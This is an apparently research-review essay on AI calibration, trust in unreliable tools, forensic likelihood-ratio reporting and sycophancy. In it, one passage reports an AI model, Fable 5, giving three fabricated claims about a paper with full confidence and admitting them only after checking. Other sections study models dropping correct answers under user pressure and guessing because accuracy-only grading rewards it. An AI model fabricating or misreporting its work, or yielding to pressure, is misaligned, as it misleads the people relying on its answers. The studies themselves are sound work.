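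These are older models, and trust in false pages may not explain the whole drop. When the pages were misleading, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, apparently because it kept searching, although answering from memory would have scored far better. Such agents need a rule for when to stop using a tool as well as a rule for when to doubt it.

The agents did much better when only the first result was wrong. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1 on the Wikipedia questions, not far below its 44.8 when every page was correct. Models can recover from bad evidence if good evidence follows. This offers some reassurance about ordinary searches, but not about a stuck gauge, which keeps giving the same wrong reading.

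Tools also affect how sure a model sounds. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the stated confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions that it got wrong with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence was 88% without tools and 95% after training to use web search. On a set of maths problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 89% after training to use a code interpreter.

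The researchers attribute this to the kind of feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas a program often fails visibly, with an error message or an impossible result. That would also explain why an executor that returns plausible but false numbers is so dangerous, since the usual warning is missing. Still, 89% confidence in wrong answers is high, and the result comes from one very small model.

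### Problems with stated error rates

None of these agents had information on how often its tool was wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gives models that information in 324 scenarios where a model works with an imperfect partner, such as an adviser, an alarm or another AI system. The prompt states how likely the partner is to succeed, how its performance may change, and what each action costs. The model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work, help the partner or pay for a backup.

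In one scenario, the partner has a 70% chance of being good at each of two kinds of job. Delegating a job reveals how well the partner does it. A backup guarantees the result but reveals nothing about the partner. The best choice therefore depends partly on what the model will need to know later. Because the prompt gives all the probabilities, the researchers could calculate the best policy exactly, using

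expected cost of an action = expected cost now + sum over feedback f of P(f) × lowest expected cost after f

The models made the best choice at all three stages in these shares of scenarios:

| Model | Best choice throughout |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% |
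| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the most from its choices. Its average loss over all decisions, right and wrong, was 8% of the difference between the best and worst available actions. It chose wrongly only about a fifth of the time, so it lost roughly 40% of that difference in an average mistake.

Many of the mistakes were unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to skip testing the partner, but Gemini 3.8 Flash bought a test in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. The seven models bought 108 of these tests in total, and 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. In another case, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The test would reduce later losses by only 0.046, so buying it raised the total expected cost from 10.009 to 10.262. GPT-5.6 Sol declined the test, and the other six models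 paid for it.

Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 scenarios and Qwen3.8 27B in 5.

Information that came as a by-product of ordinary work was even easier for models to miss. In a route-planning scenario, a model could reserve the routes that two advisers suggested, at an immediate expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Reserving both routes reveals only that at least one worked, whereas relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right. That information lowers the expected total over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose to reserve the two routes.

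In seven cases, the researchers could compare a scenario like this with a matching one that offered an explicit audit for a fee. In all seven, Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit but missed the by-product, so it was willing to pay for information only when the scenario labelled it as such.

Bad arithmetic doesn't explain all of these errors. For 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also ran a version that supplied the exact posterior probabilities, so the models only had to choose an action. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six and made three new ones.

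Small models can also struggle with the probabilities. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen 9B reported probabilities based on sensors of known reliability. Its average error was zero with the least reliable sensors and rose as they improved, to about 8 percentage points at the next level. A useless sensor leaves the prior unchanged, so the model only has to calculate a new probability when the sensor is informative.

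### Ignoring a good source

Models can also give a narrow source too little weight. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave four open models sensor data that contradicted a user's claim. In a typical case, the user claimed to be sitting at a desk, but the motion readings came from someone walking. The sensor data was always right, yet when the models chose among four activities, they picked the correct one at most 1.6% of the time. A model with 35 billion parameters did no better than one with 4 billion.

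The format of the data seems to explain much of this. The motion readings were lists of raw figures, such as an average acceleration of 0.2801 along one axis. With a smart-home log that named rooms, the models favored the sensor data in 8% to 38% of cases. With labelled health readings, such as a resting heart rate of 95 compared with a usual 65, the range was 5% to 55%.

The researchers describe the models as trusting users over sensors, but the models may have been unable to read the figures. One remedy suppressed the influence of the user's claim inside the model. This raised accuracy on the motion data to between 22% and 28%, about what random guessing among four options would achieve, so the models apparently had no other basis for their answers.

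Anyone who can't interpret an instrument's raw output should give it little weight. It is better to add a specialized tool that can interpret it. For example, a small classifier trained on motion data could convert sensor readings into a label that a language model can read, such as "walking", with a measured error rate.

Models can also give images too little weight. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a test in which models estimated a quantity from an image and a sentence that disagreed slightly. Inverse-variance weighting would have given the image a weight between 0.15 and 0.54, depending on the model. The actual weights were between 0.01 and 0.49, and the two models that were worst at reading the image also fell furthest below their ideal weight. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, found that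 a model can perform well with one kind of input and still combine two poorly. GPT-5 Mini estimated almost perfectly from text but made poor use of an accompanying image.

### Visible and hidden unreliability

Models do better when a source looks unreliable. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small models a picture and a passage of text that supported different answers. They then blurred the picture or replaced some of the words at random. The models gradually shifted towards whichever source was clearer. Their preferences fitted the formula

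log odds = prior log odds + a × (evidence from text) + b × (evidence from image)

where a and b are fixed for each model and type of question. An ideal receiver with independent sources would have a = b = 1. The models departed from this, as the radiologists did, but the formula predicted their choices much better than a rule of always following the more convincing source.

Blur and scrambled words are visible in the input, but an altered search result or a false sum looks exactly like a good one, so the model has to question the tool's reliability without any cue from the data. Chu and Huang asked the model about reliability directly in their scenarios, while the agent in the experiments with altered tools had to raise the question on its own.

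Claude Sonnet 5, which was tested both ways, chose 29 unnecessary checks in 32 scenarios when checking was a listed option, yet it adopted 59% of the false answers from altered web searches. It therefore checks too much when someone has already suggested that checking may be necessary, and too little when nobody has.

Telling a model how reliable a tool's results are isn't enough by itself either. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to the false search results and told six models to take them into account. Without labels, the models adopted 75.4% of the false answers. With a reliability of 0.95 they adopted 73.7%, and with 0.10 they adopted 71.5%. If the labels mean the chance that a result is right, a drop from 95% to 10% should change almost every decision, but it changed about one in fifty. The labels "Low" and "High" worked slightly better, with adoption rates of 70.3% and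 74.9%.

So a model may solve a problem about reliability correctly and still neglect the same kind of number when it appears as a label on a web page. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well in Chu and Huang's scenarios, wasn't among the models that received the labels.

### Remedies

Changing the instructions helps a little. Yang and colleagues tested three prompts on the same six models. One told the agent to compare what a tool returned with its own knowledge, another told it to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third told it to report any conflict and explain the basis for its answer. The first figure in each cell is the adoption rate for false outputs, and the second is accuracy when the tool was right:

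| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4%, 94.2% | 39.0%, 68.1% | 40.2%, 99.8% |
| Compare with own knowledge | 67.6%, 90.9% | 29.3%, 63.7% | 31.2%, 100.0% |
| Verify with more calls | 70.0%, 94.2% | 35.2%, 69.9% | 30.4%, 99.9% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0%, 93.3% | 38.0%, 66.4% | 38.6%, 99.9% |

Telling agents to report conflicts had the least effect on how often they adopted false results. Comparing reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but also made the agents reject some good information. Whether comparing is better than verifying depends on how often the tool fails. With search, comparing prevents 2.4 more adoptions than verifying for every 100 false results, but loses 3.3 more correct answers for every 100 good ones. If those mistakes are equally bad, comparing is better than verifying only when more than about 58% of results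 are false, and a tool that unreliable shouldn't be used anyway.

The test probably understates the value of verifying, because further searches led to the same false answer. In practice, an agent could check with a tool that fails for different reasons, for example by working out a rough answer by hand before running the code.

Rejecting a bad result helps only if the agent has something better to fall back on. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a filter that repeated each query and accepted the result only if the answers were consistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the filter rejected nearly all the misleading results, but the final answers improved only modestly because the model often didn't know the answer itself. The filter made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Warning the agents that their tools might be unreliable also helped only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes expressed more doubt in its reasoning when the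 evidence was misleading, but runs in which it expressed more doubt were more likely to fail.

Training has had mixed effects. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search tasks with several standard methods. The largest reduction in adoption was 4.7 percentage points, and the method that achieved it also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the search results were good. Some methods increased adoption. Xuan and colleagues had more success improving models' stated confidence by rewarding accurate confidence as well as correct answers.

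Another approach uses the model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the activations of three models could tell false code outputs from correct ones almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.993), even when the model went on to report the false answer. Pushing the activations in the corresponding direction made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false outputs and answer more accurately, with no loss when the tool was right. The other two models adopted fewer false outputs without a similar gain in accuracy, and a stronger push harmed all three.

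Developers can also test the tool instead of changing the model. A program running alongside the agent could send the code executor a few sums with known answers each day and disconnect it if any come back wrong. For a classifier, the same program could record hits and false alarms, use them to calculate a posterior probability, and give the agent that probability instead of a bare label. The agent would still have to decide what to do, but it would no longer need to guess how reliable the tool is.

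## What an AI owes to those who rely on it

A language model that consults a classifier is a receiver, but it becomes a source when it writes an answer, and whoever gets that answer has to decide how much weight to give it. A pressure gauge is also a source, but it can only show a number, so it owes its user nothing. Its maker owes the user a specification of what the gauge measures, its range and accuracy, and how often it should be recalibrated. It is harder to say what an AI owes its users, because it can comment on its own answers.

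### Who owes what?

The best argument for placing duties on the AI itself is that nothing else is present when it answers. A developer can publish an average error rate, but it can't know that a particular answer depended on one blurred page of a scanned contract. The AI has the page and can tell the user about the blur. It also seems to have information about its own reliability that it could report. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but their stated confidence largely doesn't match it.

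The argument against an AI owing such duties is that duties usually come with consequences for breaking them. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested AI agents on financial documents and points out that an analyst who signs a report may face legal action over it, while the model faces no consequences. While helping to prepare the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results along with three false claims about the paper and its design, all in the same confident tone. The model admitted this only after Sánchez checked the files, writing, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The admission carried no penalty for the model. Placing duties on an AI might also give its developer an excuse to avoid responsibility.

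Most of the responsibility should probably fall on developers, because they can run large tests, change the model and pay damages, though they can't foresee every use. Receivers know the stakes and often have a better prior, but some, such as a patient asking about a lump, can't run a validation study first.

It makes sense to give each job to whoever can do it. The developer should measure and publish the error rates, the AI should report what is particular to the case, and the receiver should supply the prior and judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. The receiver needs the same report whether or not an AI can have obligations in the full moral sense, and the developer can be held accountable if the AI doesn't provide one.

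### What the receiver needs to know

Suppose an engineer gives an AI a recording of a pump and asks whether a bearing is failing. About one such pump in ten has a failing bearing, and the sound in the recording is six times as common with failing bearings as with good ones. A good reply would put the chance at 40% and give both of those figures, because the engineer would find "probably not, but check it" hard to use.

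The engineer can use the 40% directly to decide whether to stop the pump. The six, like the likelihood ratio in the specialist's reply to the family doctor, is meant to be combined with whatever else the engineer knows, such as that the pump ran dry last week.

The reply should also state which kinds of pump the developer tested, because error rates from small water pumps may not apply to a large oil pump. If the AI used the same sensor data as the plant's alarm, it should mention that, so that the engineer doesn't count one signal twice. Someone also has to tell the engineer when the model is updated, because the engineer's record of past answers describes the earlier version.

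A second AI may be less independent than it looks. Sánchez compared models from six companies and found that they tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 with a provisional regrading, so its size is uncertain.

One probability for a whole answer also can't show which sentence is wrong, as the Fable 5 case illustrates. Sánchez therefore asks for "receipts", which link each claim to a passage the reader can open and check. An ordinary citation is weaker, because a model can cite a real document that doesn't support the claim.

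### How forensic scientists report evidence

Forensic scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because they report to judges and juries who know other things about the case and must decide it. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, in its *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), recommends that experts report a likelihood ratio for one side's account of events against the other's. It advises against giving the probability that either account is true, since that also depends on the rest of the evidence.

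The guideline calls for experts to write down what they would expect to find under each account before they examine anything. This makes it harder to change the question afterwards. In one of its examples, someone has kicked in a double-glazed window with two distinguishable sheets of glass. The examiner expects many fragments of both sheets on the culprit's clothes, but finds only two fragments on the suspect, both matching the same sheet. It would be misleading to switch to the easier question of whether those two fragments came from that sheet.

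Invented figures show how much the choice of question matters. If 1 in 500 stray pieces of glass would match the sheet, the likelihood ratio for the easier question, whether the fragments came from the sheet, is 500. But suppose that only 1 in 1,000 people who kicked in the window would come away with so little glass, and that 1 in 20 uninvolved people have a couple of stray fragments from a single source on their clothes. Then 1 in 10,000 uninvolved people have fragments that match, and the ratio for the question of who broke the window is only 10. An AI can also substitute an easier question, by reporting how closely a clause matches a search when the user asked whether the contract allows a sale.

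ENFSI also says a report should include the background information the expert used, the competing accounts, the items examined, and a warning that new information may change the conclusion. The report can express the ratio in words, on a scale where 1,000 to 10,000 counts as "strong support". That phrase is easy to misread, because with a prior of 1 in 100,000, a ratio of 5,000 leaves the probability below 5%.

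The practice has spread. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to bring it to nearly sixty European laboratories, and the institute has worked this way since 2010. Since April 2025, North American DNA laboratories have also had guidelines from the working group SWGDAM (2025) for reporting likelihood ratios.

### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

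Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayes' rule tells people to multiply their prior odds by their own likelihood ratio, not by an expert's. The two can differ even if everyone agrees about the science, because "guilty" and "not guilty" each cover several scenarios:

likelihood ratio = sum over guilty scenarios of (weight × probability of the evidence) ÷ sum over innocent scenarios of (weight × probability of the evidence)

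The weights are how probable each scenario is, given guilt or given innocence, and they belong to the person deciding.

In a hypothetical case, a partial DNA profile certainly matches the defendant. It would match an unrelated person with a probability of one in a million and a brother with a probability of 1 in 100. A juror who is sure that no brother was involved has a likelihood ratio of a million. Another juror thinks that, if the defendant is innocent, there is a 1% chance that a brother did it. For that juror, the probability of a match if the defendant is innocent is 0.01 × 0.01 plus about one in a million, so the ratio falls to about 9,900. The jurors' ratios differ by a factor of about a hundred because they disagree about whether a brother could be involved, and the DNA expert has no special knowledge of that.

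Lund and Iyer also want experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions, since even professional statisticians can't show that one model is the correct one.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call this a straw man, saying nobody has ever proposed that jurors must adopt the expert's ratio. The expert explains the ratio and how she reached it, lawyers cross-examine her, and the jury accepts, rejects or adapts the ratio. They also argue that a likelihood ratio has no true value because it describes someone's state of knowledge. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues instead that the ratio estimates a true but unknown value and that courts should hear how precise that estimate is.

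Both sides of the first dispute accept that a number without an explanation isn't enough. But Gittelson and colleagues' reply relies heavily on cross-examination, and most people who use an AI never cross-examine it. So the AI should volunteer more than an expert witness has to. In the DNA example, it could report the figures for a stranger and for a brother separately, and let each receiver weight them.

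How to word such a report is still unclear. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025) reviews research on how well people understand likelihood ratios and concludes that existing studies don't answer the question.

### Measuring calibration

Forensic experts can leave the final probability to the court, but people usually want one from an AI, and the developer then has to check whether its probabilities are any good. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 80% to 90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

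ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest probabilities get the best expected score. If the true chance of being right is p and the source states q, the expected score is

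p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The source controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p. With p at 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the penalty were the size of the gap instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the source would do best to exaggerate.

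ECE isn't a proper scoring rule. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, a model can get a perfect ECE by always stating its overall accuracy, like the forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Suppose that three forecasters each assess the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are targets. The second and third pick out the same 200 suspicious cases, which contain 80 of the targets:

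| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% for every case | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Informative | 40% for 200 cases, 2.5% for 800 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 90% for the same 200, 1% for 800 | 0.112 | 0.118 | 0.83 |

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the receiver should act when the probability of a target is above 20%. A receiver who listens to the base-rate forecaster never acts and misses all 100 targets, for a total harm of 400, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 4. A receiver who listens to either of the other forecasters acts on the 200 suspicious cases, which gives 120 false alarms and 20 misses, for a total harm of 200.

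Calibration still matters. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold for acting would be 50%, and a receiver who believed the overconfident forecaster's 90% would act on all 200 cases and make 140 mistakes. Never acting would lead to only 100. A receiver with a record of past cases could fix this by reading 90% as 40%, but couldn't correct the base-rate forecaster this way, because it gives the same number for every case.

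### How well calibrated are current models?

Sánchez asked models from six companies 41 questions about an invented finance and insurance archive, three times each. Sometimes the models had only the documents they needed, and sometimes they had the whole archive. With only the needed documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 95% of those were right.

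GPT-5.6-sol therefore behaved much like the base-rate forecaster, but with the wrong base rate. A user could learn to read 98% as 83%, but would get little help deciding which answers to check. Fable 5's confidence estimates were more useful, though they became less accurate when it had to search the whole archive. In that setting, its answers at 90% confidence or above averaged 93.5% confidence, and 89% of them were right.

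In the whole-archive test, the six models together gave 72% of their wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80% or more. The automatic grader had rejected some correct answers, and under the provisional regrading the figure fell to about half. One person at a company ran this small test, so it can't rank the models, but it does show that high stated confidence is still a poor guarantee of a correct answer.

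ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 somewhat older models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about level with the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

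Gemini 3.1 Pro's low Brier score came partly from its accuracy, since it was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its stated confidence must have helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, behind Google's older 2.5 models. A company that measured an older model's calibration and then switched to this one would have relied on figures that no longer applied. A developer ought to announce this kind of change.

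Long tasks make calibration harder because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) report in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that an agent's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.121 on factual questions and 0.656 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They then trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words at each step. On the hard exam, this reduced the ECE to 0.031, but the AUC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The program had apparently learned that the agent was usually wrong, but it was only slightly better than the agent's stated confidence at identifying which answers were right.

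### What training rewards

Reasoning models learn partly by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and an admission of doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this reward with one that also penalises bad confidence estimates. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, their reward is

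z − (q − z)²

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and then tested it on six other sets of questions as well:

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

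With the ordinary reward, the model apparently became more accurate on the trained task while claiming near-certainty about everything, which would explain why its calibration seemed to improve there. A model that always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have an ECE of 0.37, exactly the reported value. On the other tasks, 100% minus 53.9% likewise gives the reported 0.46. The AUC of the model's confidence was 0.50 in both cases.

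A confidence penalty could in principle teach a model to give answers it knows are wrong and state 0% confidence in them. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty doesn't create this incentive. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p², so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. With a logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

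*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training turned most of a model's confident errors into errors with low stated confidence. A receiver can deal with these errors by checking low-confidence answers.

Developers may have little reason to do this while the best-known tests count only right answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, work that comes mostly from OpenAI, point out that under such grading a guess can only help. Their remedy is to subtract L points for an error and to state this penalty in the question. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right exceeds

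L ÷ (1 + L)

This is the same as the action threshold, with a penalty of L for a false alarm and 1 for a miss. If L is 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 difficult factual questions, with different stated penalties for wrong answers. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. The researchers also had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it lowered the models' scores under ordinary accuracy grading and raised them only when the question stated the penalty. A developer who chooses models by accuracy would therefore reject a change that makes them more reliable.

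### When the signal follows the user

An AI's answer is also less informative if it shifts towards what the user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. A drug dog's alert becomes less informative in much the same way when its handler's suspicion influences it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" When users asserted something false, the models abandoned between 13% and 27.5% of their initially correct judgments.

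Suppose an AI, asked neutrally, endorses 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 19. If it gives up 13% to 27.5% of its correct objections when users push their claims, it will endorse 17% to 31% of the false claims. Even if it still endorses 95% of the true ones, the ratio falls to between 3 and 5.5.

A model can reasonably move somewhat towards the view of a user who objects, since the user may know something, and people probably ask "Are you sure?" more often about answers that look wrong. But repeating a claim adds almost no evidence. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models and found that they adopted the user's answer 15.0% of the time when the user simply repeated it. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked slightly less well. The difficulty of checking the claim mattered much more. The models almost always held firm on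 well-established facts, but on puzzles they gave way more often when the user's answer took more clues to refute. They were therefore least reliable on the claims that users would also find hardest to check.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that the form of pressure did matter for models that interpret images. Plainly stating the wrong answer affected their reasoning the most, more than appealing to authority or to what other people think. The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of task.

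It is less clear whether training a model to agree with users also makes its stated confidence less accurate. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that expected calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance. A model can be sycophantic and still be reasonably well calibrated on average, so developers need to test for each problem separately.

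An AI can mislead people by agreeing with them, even if everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule using examples from a chatbot. The examples were all valid, but a standard GPT model tended to choose ones that fitted the user's current guess. People who used it were less likely to discover the rule, yet their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points. A good report should therefore include the evidence against the user's view, since checking that each sentence is true won't reveal that this evidence is missing.

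As with human experts, it helps to ask before giving an opinion. If an AI changes its answer, it should state which new fact or argument changed it. If there was none, its confidence should stay about the same.

### Do people use a stated confidence well?

A well-calibrated confidence estimate is useful only if the receiver responds to it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan's summary adds that combinations had better prospects on tasks where people outperformed the AI. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's models, and we can learn little from the average about what a stated confidence contributes.

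Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy reported in 2020 that people who saw a model's confidence while predicting strangers' incomes relied on the model more when it was confident and less when it wasn't, but their decisions didn't become more accurate overall. One likely reason is that they knew little that the model didn't, so they had no better way to predict when its confidence was low. The radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities did have knowledge the AI lacked, but they didn't improve on average either.

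Words may work better than numbers for some readers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising correct answers. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. A developer who trains a model to state honest probabilities should therefore also check its tone, because a long, confident explanation can lead people to trust an answer too much even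 when the model gives it an honest 60% chance of being right.
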